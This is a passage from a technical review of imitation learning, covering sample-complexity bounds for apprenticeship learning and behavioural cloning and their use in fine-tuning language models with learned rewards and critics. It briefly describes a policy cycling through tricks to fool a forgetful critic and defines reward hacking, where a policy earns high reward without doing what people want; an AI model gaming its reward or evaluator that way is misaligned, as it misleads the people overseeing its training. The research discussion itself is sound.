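Most of these guarantees assume that the learner can act exactly as the expert does. A humanoid robot that starts near the rim of a basketball hoop can learn to drop the ball in, but this is useless if it can't jump that high. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues study this situation in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025). They cite a lower bound for a family of problems with up to $2^T$ policies, in which the number of queries the learner needs is proportional to the number of policies. These queries may be questions about the expert's values or calls to a simulator that can start from any state, so resets alone don't help.

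Their positive result depends on a quantity $\varepsilon_\Pi$. At the expert's states, it compares the largest improvement that any choice of actions could bring with the largest that the learner's policies can achieve, and takes the worst case over rewards and current policies. With unlimited demonstrations, after $n$ rounds the shortfall is at most

$$T\varepsilon_\Pi + T^2\varepsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{n}},$$

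where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the policy search. More practice shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend adding states from other recordings, such as mediocre runs by the same robot, because the learner can reach them. The reward still comes from the expert's demonstrations. The extra data help most if they cover the states the best feasible policy would visit. In their experiments, including a maze where the learner can't reach some of the expert's states, these resets worked better than FILTER's.

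### Why the choice of reset states matters

Work on reinforcement learning with a known reward shows a risk of broadening the resets. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses policy search by dynamic programming when the resets cover other states as well as the good ones. Even when the coverage condition is slightly stronger and the best policy is among the candidates, the method can need a number of runs exponential in the episode length. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) proves an exponential lower bound, obtained with GPT-5.6 Pro, for every deterministic algorithm that returns one of the candidate policies. The bound holds even if the resets produce every state at least a quarter as often as any policy visits it.

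In Li's example, a correct early move raises the final reward from some reset states and lowers it by the same amount from others, unless the learner also guesses a long sequence of later moves. The learner therefore can't tell from the average reward which move was right. If the resets used only the states that the best policy visits, a wrong move would lower the reward from ½ to 0, and working backwards would solve the problem easily. MMDP's polynomial bound relies on such resets, drawn from the expert's distribution of states, and on the expert's policy being among the candidates.

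A stronger coverage condition helps only somewhat. Suppose no single move leads to any state more than $C$ times as often as the resets do. Li's algorithm then learns the policy in blocks of $\sqrt T$ steps, and the number of runs grows like $(|A|C)^{2\sqrt T}$, which is about $10^{24}$ with two actions, $C = 8$ and $T = 100$ steps.

Even without resets, a learner can avoid needing exponentially many interactions if the environment has enough structure. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list several polynomial bounds. With total reward at most 1, one method for a deterministic expert needs on the order of $T|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^2$ practice episodes, ignoring logarithms. Their own method keeps every transition model that fits the data well and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable one,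 which makes it explore. The number of episodes it needs grows with $\log|\mathcal{P}|$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of candidate models, rather than directly with the number of states. On a tree whose branches could lead anywhere, $\log|\mathcal{P}|$ is exponential in $T$, so the bound is consistent with the one by Swamy and colleagues. These guarantees count only interactions, not computation. The best combination of policy and model in each round is hard to compute, and the practical version of the method only approximates it.

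## How many demonstrations are needed, compared with copying actions

A learner can often practice more on its own, but more demonstrations take more of an expert's time. Abbeel and Ng derive their bound on the number of demonstrations from how accurately the expert's feature expectations can be estimated from $m$ demonstrations.

### The bound of 2004

Each demonstration gives one discounted total per feature, which lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ puts it between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $m$ independent quantities of this kind can stray from its mean. For feature $i$ and any $\tau > 0$,

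$$\Pr\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\big|\hat\mu_E(i) - \mu_E(i)\big| > \tau\Big] \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 m}.$$

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the $k$ features is off by more than $\tau$ is at most the sum of the $k$ separate probabilities, which is at most $2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. This bound is at most $\delta$ once $m \ge \ln(2k/\delta)/(2\tau^2)$.

Abbeel and Ng give half of $\varepsilon$ to the loop's own margin and half to the estimate, so they need $\|\hat\mu_E - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon/2$. The Euclidean length of a vector is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times its largest coordinate, so it is enough that no coordinate is off by more than $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. Putting $\tau = (1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ into the condition on $m$ gives their second theorem:

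$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With this many demonstrations, the final mix of policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under every allowed reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The formula for this number doesn't include the number of states or actions. The product $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ is the error as a fraction of the largest possible total reward, so a longer horizon doesn't raise the number of demonstrations needed for a given percentage error.

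For 64 features, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, the bound is $12{,}800 \times \ln 2{,}560$, or about 100,450 demonstrations.

### Measuring the error by its largest coordinate

Syed and Schapire's 2007 bound has no factor $k$ in front:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}, \qquad \varepsilon' \le \frac{\varepsilon}{3}.$$

With the same numbers, the bound is now $1{,}800 \times \ln 2{,}560$, or about 14,130. Including both signs of every feature raises it only to about 15,390.

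The saving comes from a different way of measuring the error. The absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so

$$|w \cdot (\hat\mu_E - \mu_E)| \le \|w\|_1\,\|\hat\mu_E - \mu_E\|_\infty \le \max_i |\hat\mu_E(i) - \mu_E(i)|.$$

The error in the expert's estimated value can't exceed the largest error in any one feature expectation. Abbeel and Ng instead bound the Euclidean length of the error vector, which requires estimating every feature expectation $\sqrt{k}$ times more accurately.

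Syed and Schapire believe that the better bound also applies to the projection algorithm, citing a personal communication from Abbeel. Part of this is easy to check. If the loop stops within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat\mu_E$, and no coordinate of $\hat\mu_E$ is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$, the two errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$ under the true reward. About 1,570 demonstrations would be enough to make every coordinate that accurate. But with so few demonstrations, $\hat\mu_E$ can still be too far, in Euclidean distance, from anything a policy can achieve, so the loop may never stop.

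In the 2004 gridworld, which also had 64 features, a few demonstrations were enough. Because its regions don't overlap, the scaled totals of any demonstration add up to 1, and the Euclidean error of the average no longer grows with $k$. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that applies to distances, then lowers the bound from 100,000 demonstrations to about 3,000. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the theorem covers the worst case over every reward at once, while the experiment used a single sparse reward and an optimal expert. Even a rough estimate of where that expert went would show which regions were worth visiting.

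### Compounding errors

Behavioural cloning needs no planner or simulator, so an important argument for the loop is that it might need fewer demonstrations. The usual argument against cloning is that its errors compound. The cloned policy learns from states the expert visited, but its mistakes take it to other states, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple calculation. An episode lasts $T$ steps, the expert earns 1 at each, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. After its first mistake it is lost and earns nothing. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$, so the average loss is

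$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \le \min\{T,\; \varepsilon T^2\}.$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the learner loses 37 of the 100 points. A classifier with the same error rate would get only one of 100 unrelated questions wrong.

In 2010, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, proved a bound for experts who may act at random. They assume that the learner trains a separate classifier for each time step, that its policy is deterministic, and that at every step it disagrees with at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the expert's actions. The state space can be infinite, and the reward can be any function of the state between 0 and $R_{\max}$, with no features. Then

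$$V(\pi) \ge V(\pi_E) - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,T^2 R_{\max}.$$

The square root comes from dividing the states into two groups. In the first, the expert takes the learner's action with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_1$. The expert spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1$ of its time in the other states, since otherwise the total disagreement would exceed $\varepsilon$. The first group adds at most $\varepsilon_1 T^2 R_{\max}$ to the loss and the second at most $(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1)\,T^2 R_{\max}$, and setting $\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt\varepsilon$ makes these bounds equal. If the expert is deterministic, the first group adds nothing, and the loss is at most $\varepsilon T^2 R_{\max}$.

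For a good expert, Syed and Schapire replace the bound on the loss with $4\varepsilon T^3 R_{\max} + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is how far the expert falls short of the best policy. Suppose an optimal expert chooses between two actions by coin toss in every state. A deterministic learner that always picks one of the two will differ from the expert half the time on average, but it loses no reward because both actions must be optimal.

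They conclude that imitating a good expert takes fewer demonstrations, because halving the error rate halves the first term, whereas under the general bound the error rate must fall to a quarter to halve the loss. This matters only when the classifier is extremely accurate, because neither bound is informative until the error rate $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(4T^2)$, which is 0.0025% for 100 steps.

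### Known and unknown transitions

Turning an error rate into a number of demonstrations requires an assumption about how hard the expert's policy is to learn. Rajaraman and colleagues assume finitely many states and an expert whose policy may change at each time step, so seeing what the expert does in a state at step 3 gives no information about what it does in that state at step 4. For a deterministic expert, cloning has an average error rate of order $|S|/m$ and a loss of order $|S|T^2/m$.

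They also prove that no learner without the transition probabilities can do better in the worst case, even if it can run $m$ episodes of its own and ask the expert what to do at each step. The hard environment has one common state, a set of rare states that each come up with probability $1/(m+1)$, and a bad state with no exit. The expert's action leads to a new random draw from the common and rare states, and any other action leads to the bad state. At a given time step, a particular rare state appears in none of the $m$ demonstrations with probability about 37%. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves it in the bad state for the rest of the episode.

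A learner that knows the transitions can do better. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues propose MIMIC-MD, which copies the expert in every state that appears in the demonstrations. Knowing both the actions and the transitions there, it can compute exactly how often the expert follows paths that stay among those states. It estimates only the remaining visits from data, and plans its actions in unfamiliar states to match them. The loss is at most of order

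$$\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{m}},\; \frac{|S|\,T^{3/2}}{m}\right\}.$$

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, show that the power $3/2$ is the best possible when there are three or more states, and that MIMIC-MD runs in polynomial time. They use the analogy of a driver who has left the road and can steer back only by knowing how the car responds.

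Knowing that the expert is optimal also helps, but only if the transitions are known too. For environments with three states and a reward only at the last step, one algorithm for optimal experts has a loss of order $1/m$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of episode length. If the expert may be suboptimal, no algorithm can guarantee a loss as low as $\sqrt{T}/m$ with high probability.

The plain loop treats all states the same way, whether or not they appear in the demonstrations. With one feature for every state-action pair, the 2004 algorithm has a worst-case loss of order $T\sqrt{|S||A|/m}$, which falls more slowly than cloning's as the number of demonstrations $m$ grows. The loop has the better guarantee when demonstrations are scarce, but cloning's becomes better once $m$ is large enough.

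### Long tasks with one demonstration

These worst-case bounds don't explain why adversarial methods such as GAIL often succeed on walking robots with a single demonstration of 1,000 steps. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, traced this success to the robot falling over after a bad move, which ends the episode.

They analyse a learner that knows the transitions and matches the expert's visits to every state and action at every time step. In their model, the expert's action earns 1 and leads to another good state, while any other action earns 0 and leads permanently to bad states. The loss is then of order

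$$\min\left\{1,\; \sqrt{|S|/m}\right\},$$

with no dependence on $T$.

They illustrate the reason with a two-step episode that starts in either of two good states with equal probability. Suppose both of two demonstrations start in the first state. Cloning has no data on the second state at step 1, so it guesses. It is wrong in a quarter of episodes and loses both points each time, for an average loss of 0.5 per episode. The matching learner can use the demonstrations of step 2, where the expert was always in a good state. A wrong move at step 1 would lead to the bad state and spoil that match, so the learner finds the expert's action in the second state without a demonstration of it. Only the last step has no later steps to guide it, so a loss of up to 1 can remain.

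Xu and colleagues compared the methods on Hopper, a one-legged robot, using one demonstration. The table shows the average shortfall in reward over five runs, and a negative number means the learner beat the expert.

| Steps in the episode | Cloning | Matching visits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Cloning was at least as good on the shortest task and failed on the long ones. With ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps, it still fell short by 1,397.

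The model is favourable, though. If every action except the expert's is fatal, a learner that knows the transitions and tries to avoid the bad states will find the expert's actions at every step but the last. One demonstration is enough, because it only has to show that the expert survives. At the other extreme, Xu and colleagues study environments in which the state never changes. There, matching visits at a later step does not help with an earlier one, and the loss is of order $T\sqrt{|S|/m}$.

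### When cloning's errors don't compound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of cloning's bad reputation depends on how one trains and analyses it. Their learner picks a policy from a class $\Pi$ of candidates by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic loss, $\sum \log\big(1/\pi(a \mid s)\big)$, over the demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$, and total rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss in value is at most

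$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

The episode length $T$ doesn't appear separately. The older argument bounds the share of steps on which the learner is wrong, multiplies by $T$ to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the episode, then multiplies by $R$ to bound the reward lost. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of a mistake directly. The learner and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever one is acting. The learner can therefore estimate it from the expert's data, and fitting whole demonstrations reduces it to order $\log|\Pi|/m$.

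This is consistent with the lower bound of 2020, because the size of $\Pi$ can depend on $T$. If the expert follows the same deterministic policy at every step, $\log|\Pi| = |S|\log|A|$, and every step of a demonstration provides data about that policy. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is $T$ times larger and the loss again grows quadratically with $T$. Most practical systems use one network for all steps, so the first case usually applies.

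The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step and omits constants and logarithms. The last three columns give the loss for $T = 100$, $|S| = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, where a learner can lose at most 100. For feature matching, $T$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Method and assumptions | Bound on the loss | $m = 10^3$ | $m = 10^5$ | $m = 10^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching $k$ features, known transitions | $T\sqrt{k/m}$ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
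| Matching all visits, known transitions, deterministic expert | $T\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/m}$ | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| The same, if every mistake is fatal | $\min\{1, \sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/m}\}$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| MIMIC-MD, known transitions, deterministic expert | $\min\{T\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/m},\, \lvert S\rvert T^{3/2}/m\}$ | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Cloning, separate policy per step, deterministic expert | $\lvert S\rvert T^2/m$ | 100 | 100 | 1 |
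| Cloning with log loss, one policy for all steps, deterministic expert | $\lvert S\rvert T/m$ | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

Once there are more demonstrations than states, cloning a single policy has a better guarantee than matching how often the expert visits each state. With ten features, alternating inverse and forward reinforcement learning does better than cloning when there are few demonstrations and worse when there are very many.

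For some classes of policies, a learner can't improve on cloning even if it knows the transitions. Foster and colleagues prove that a loss of order $T/m$ is unavoidable in some environments, even with two states, two candidate policies, known transitions and an expert who answers questions. Suppose that one episode in 100 starts in a rare state and stays there, and that only one of two actions earns a point per step in that state. With 100 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that none includes the rare state. The learner must then guess which action earns the point, and with 1,000-step episodes the expected loss from guessing is about 1.8 points per episode. Planning can't help, because the transitions are the same for both actions.

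Experts who act at random are harder to imitate. The loss from cloning is then mainly of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|/m}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward, and no method can avoid a loss of order $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved a faster rate, $|S|T^2\log m/m$, for cloning such experts, but only for the loss averaged over possible sets of demonstrations, where sets that make the learner better than the expert offset sets that make it worse.

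In their experiments, Foster and colleagues scaled rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same at every episode length. Cloning's shortfall didn't grow with longer episodes on a walking robot or the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences require a more complicated policy. The learners used the same network design as the expert, which guarantees that the expert belongs to $\Pi$. If the best policy in $\Pi$ disagrees with a deterministic expert on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of steps, the standard form of cloning, which minimises the number of wrong actions, can lose a further $RT\varepsilon_0$, so errors compound again. The Hopper results don't conflict with the theorem either, since with one demonstration the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

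### Simple rewards and complicated policies

More recent bounds allow a direct comparison between learning a reward and learning a policy. Li and colleagues (2025) scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Their adversarial method needs on the order of $\sigma_E^2\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward. Cloning needs on the order of $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations if the expert is deterministic, where $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies. If the expert is stochastic, the bound for cloning has the same form as the adversarial one, with $\log|\Pi|$ in place of $\log|\mathcal{R}|$.

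The two logarithms can differ greatly, as they do in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, which has 16,384 cells and four moves. There, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 22,700 for deterministic policies, while $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is about 295 if each of the 64 weights can take 100 values. For an error of 10%, these formulas give at most 7,400 demonstrations for the adversarial method and 227,000 for cloning. Cloning has the lower bound only for errors below roughly 0.3%, where the $\varepsilon^2$ in the adversarial bound outweighs its smaller logarithm. The 2004 comparison with cell-by-cell copying also found that copying needed more demonstrations.

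The learner doesn't need to know the transitions in advance if it can interact with the environment. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 method for deterministic experts that learns the transitions this way. With rewards of up to 1 per step, it needs on the order of $|S|T^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, the same as MIMIC-MD. But in some cases the learner still needs on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, however much it interacts with the environment.

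Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give a more basic reason why the set of rewards matters. When transitions are deterministic, the min-max method is equivalent to maximum likelihood, so it amounts to cloning with log loss, restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some candidate reward. In this setting, the loop has a statistical advantage only if the candidate rewards rule out policies that cloning would have to consider. A few well-chosen features rule out many of these policies, but a separate feature for every state and action may rule out almost none.

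For linear rewards, they prove that the relative entropy between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories shrinks like $1/m$ towards the smallest value that the features allow. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank like $1/\sqrt{m}$. The faster rate doesn't carry over to the loss in value. For a soft-optimal expert, which acts at random, Foster and colleagues' inequality turns a relative entropy of order $1/m$ into a loss of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the loss still takes about four times as many demonstrations.

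## Language models trained from demonstrations, and what the learned reward means

Each inverse step produces a reward, but the performance guarantees cover only the policy. The last reward can be a poor guide to what the expert wanted, which matters if a user wants to keep it, for example to train a second robot or to check another policy's behaviour.

In the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the weights are $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, the remaining gap between the expert and the learner. The weights shrink to zero as the learner improves. Scaling them back up doesn't help much, because their direction is also unstable. On the three endless loops, it kept swinging between the two features.

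In Syed and Schapire's game, the reward weights add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, but the reward player puts them on the features where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest. No policy can beat their fast expert on speed or on staying on the road, but MWAL matched this expert on both with far fewer collisions. Any weight on collisions would give MWAL's policy a lead, so the weight on collisions is zero at equilibrium, and a second car trained on this reward would have no reason to avoid other cars.

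### A classifier that recognises the expert

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares Abbeel and Ng's 2004 max-margin algorithm with his own proposal for training AI systems to mimic people. In each round of the algorithm, the inverse step uses a support vector machine to find a classifier that separates the human expert from every policy the reinforcement learner has produced so far. The learner then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. Abbeel and Ng call this classifier a reward function. Christiano finds both names reasonable but prefers "classifier" because it need not match the reward people care about. On this reading, weights that shrink to zero are a sign of success, because the classifier can no longer separate the learner from the expert.

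Christiano notes that the 2004 paper assumes, for simplicity, that the true reward is linear in the features and that the learner can do as well as the human under any linear reward. He is more interested in what happens when the second assumption fails, as in a video game where the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't learn to. Eva may then decide that whoever collects a star is human, and a learner trained to get stars may score very few points.

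Suppose, for example, that the features are the score and the star, and that the expert has $\mu_E = (0.8, 0.5)$. The learner can play for points, which gives $(0.8, 0)$, or chase the star clumsily, which gives $(0.1, 0.2)$. The mix closest to the expert chases the star in 19% of games and averages a score of 0.67, although the learner could have matched the expert's 0.8. The remaining gap is $w = (0.13, 0.46)$, so the final reward weights the star 3.5 times as heavily as the score. The weights never reach zero, and they mostly reflect what the learner cannot do.

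Christiano proposes that the expert, Hugh, change how he plays. Hugh inspects the classifier, then tries to score highly while looking like Arthur. If the classifier is linear, he may only need to read its weights. If collecting stars distinguishes him from Arthur, he stops collecting them, and Eva trains again. Christiano expects this to be much harder in general, since a human may be unable to play the way an AI does. An AI assistant might help by carrying out the human's simple instructions, such as moving to a given point.

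He also explains that Eva has to remember old policies because, if she trained only against Arthur's latest one, the two could cycle forever, with Eva losing every time. The max-margin version avoids this by keeping every policy on its list.

Christiano concludes that, for AI alignment, the 2004 algorithm is a form of imitation that uses rewards as a technical tool. It reproduces every quirk of the expert that a linear function of the features can measure, and it is designed only to match the expert's performance. Many safety researchers had lost interest in imitation because of this limit on performance. Christiano thinks they gave up too early, because demonstrators who use AI systems can perform far above the unaided human level, though he calls the extent of this a big open question. He thinks a more serious problem is that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the same goal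 in another way.

### Fine-tuning with a learned reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This can be modelled as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and each action leads to exactly one next state. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which pair prompts with good responses. This supervised fine-tuning maximizes the probability of the demonstrated tokens, so it is behavioural cloning with log loss.

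Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, tried to get more from the same demonstrations by learning a reward $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Their forward step maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

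The inverse step fits $r$ so that the demonstrations are likely under this policy. As in the maximum entropy method, each update raises the reward of a demonstrated response and lowers the reward of one the model has just generated.

Suppose three responses are equally likely under the original model, but only one appears in the demonstrations. Cloning gives that response all the probability. With rewards limited to between 0 and $\beta$, the reward-based policy gives it 58% and each of the others 21%. Li and colleagues see keeping some probability on the other responses as an advantage when the original model already contains useful knowledge.

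Li and colleagues give two algorithms, one that uses a separate reward model and one that computes the reward from the policy as $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Both converge to a stationary point of the likelihood, but they acknowledge that it isn't clear what the policy converges to.

The experiments give only weak support for alternating many times. The runs with a separate reward model trained the reward once and then the policy once. The other algorithm, tested on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, raised the average score on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03 with ten rounds of newly generated responses. With the same amount of training, two rounds gave 61.02 and sixteen gave 60.25.

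Their most interesting result concerns the reward. They trained only on the preferred responses from pairs that people had judged. Afterwards, both algorithms gave the preferred responses a higher probability than the rejected ones, while supervised fine-tuning gave the rejected ones a higher probability. Comparing the demonstrations with the model's own responses evidently taught it something about quality that copying the demonstrations didn't.

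Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the instability of adversarial training. They got GAIL to work on T5 models only by starting from a cloned model, and found it very hard to stabilise on the PaLM 2 family. Their preferred method needs no alternation. It adds a penalty to the cloning loss, so that for each demonstrated token it minimises

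$$\lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $v$ is a learned value function and $s'$ is the next state. The expression inside the square is the reward implied by the policy and the values, so the penalty keeps that reward small. The method brought modest gains in accuracy over cloning and clearly more varied text.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then checked whether the implied reward tracked quality, using a version of the method that also trains on some of the model's own text. The reward's rank correlation with standard scores was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for maths problems, which are graded only on the final number. For a model trained by behavioural cloning, the correlations were close to zero. The team found that including the model's own text was important for consistent correlations on every task.

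### A reasoning model and its critic

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks the answer, but no such program exists for poems or research reports. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is a poor substitute, because demonstrations often contain the answer without the reasoning behind it.

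Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train the model against a critic and use only questions with expert answers. Their system, RARO, uses the same neural network as policy and critic. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes reasoning and an answer for each of a batch of questions, 16 times per question.
2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the one it takes for the expert's or declares a tie.
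3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie on the maths tasks.
4. The critic also judges old answers from a stored collection, which supply half of its training comparisons.
5. A policy-gradient step updates the shared network for both roles at once.

A critic that earns 0.55 for a tie should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. If the policy's answers became indistinguishable from the expert's, every comparison would be a tie and every answer would earn 0.6. The reward would then contain no information, just as $w$ contains none when it reaches zero.

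The team tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of general maths problems. All figures in the table are percentages. For poems, they show the share that GPT-5 judged better than the human original, and the rest are accuracies.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems, 7B |
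|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Best other method without a verifier | 40.4 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | – |

RARO performed nearly as well as training with a verifier on Countdown, where answers are easy to check. On DeepMath, checking an answer often means solving the problem, and RARO trailed by about 9 points. RARO also needed more training steps on Countdown, and each step took 15% longer there and 32% longer on DeepMath.

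Removing the stored answers did more damage than removing any other component. The smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, slightly below supervised fine-tuning. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing wildly. Cai and colleagues explain that the policy was cycling through a few tricks that the critic had forgotten, until the critic broke down and labeled every comparison a tie. Christiano described this kind of endless cycling.

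The performance guarantees for the earlier algorithms do not apply to RARO. Its derivation assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward, but in practice the policy has been trained for only one more step. Cai and colleagues leave a bound on sample complexity to future work.

A version of the matching argument holds for neural networks, but under a demanding condition. Suppose that no critic in some class can classify a single answer as the expert's or the policy's with accuracy above $\tfrac12 + \delta$. Then the expert's average reward exceeds the policy's by at most $2\delta$ under any reward between 0 and 1, provided the class contains every test of the form "is this reward above $c$?". A trained critic's failure to distinguish the answers doesn't establish this condition, because a better critic might succeed. On DeepMath, the smallest model was wrong on 59% of the test problems,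 and on those problems a critic that could check the maths would always identify the expert's answer. But RARO's critic ended up outputting a tie in about 70% of comparisons. The policy was close to the limit of what this critic could distinguish, but still far from the expert.

### Stronger judges

If the critic is the weak point, a stronger one should help. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train the generator and the critic as separate Qwen3 models, so they can enlarge the critic alone. The critic receives the answer without the reasoning and estimates the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. This probability is the generator's only reward. If the critic is already classifying very accurately, they skip its update so that the generator can catch up.

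On four-digit multiplication, the generator reached the same accuracy when trained with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as with an exact checker. On a code-editing version of Countdown, supervised fine-tuning reached about 45%, and training with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook training with the exact reward after 4,000 steps. However, Bou and colleagues trained longer with the judge than with the exact reward and reported each run's best score on held-out problems, which favours longer runs.

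They also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Human scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those written by leading commercial models. This test measures how closely the abstracts resemble real ones, which is what the judge rewards, and gives little evidence about whether the proposed research is any good.

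### How the reward depends on the learner

In *distillation*, the expert is a stronger language model and the learner is a smaller one. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced an adversarial version for teachers that reveal only their text, with a discriminator that learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what this reward is. If the teacher gives response $y$ with probability $\tau(y \mid x)$, and the student responses used to train the discriminator have distribution $q(y \mid x)$, the ideal score is

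$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ doesn't affect which response scores higher. The rest of the reward depends on the student as much as on the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives one kind of response 80% of the time and a second kind 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. The first kind then scores $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ higher than the second. Once the student matches the teacher, the difference is zero, although the teacher's preference hasn't changed.

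Ma and colleagues take half of the discriminator's comparisons from a pool of recent ones, so that a sudden change in the student moves the reward less. In the example, the difference falls to 2.01 if the student used to give both kinds of response equally often. With GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, using the pool raised the scores of two students, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on fresh responses alone.

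The reward in Li and colleagues' method is steadier still, because it compares the expert with the original model, which stays frozen. At an exact solution it is $\beta \log(\pi_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, which doesn't vanish when the learner matches the expert. But because the reward is relative to the original model, it can have a different effect when reused on another model. Suppose the expert gives two kinds of response 80% and 20% of the time, and the original model gives each 50% of the time. Training on the reward then multiplies the odds of the first kind by 4, which makes the original model match the expert. If a developer applies the same reward to a newer model that already matches the expert, that model will give the first kind 94% of the time.

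### Whether to separate the reward from the policy

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that developers shouldn't learn the reward and the policy together. They call the result "Alignment Waste", meaning safety work that developers can't transfer to a new model or correct without retraining. They say the reward and the policy adapt to each other in an unstable way, which can lead to *reward hacking*, where a policy earns a high reward without doing what people want. And if the policy never explores some kind of behaviour, the learned reward won't reflect that behaviour's value.

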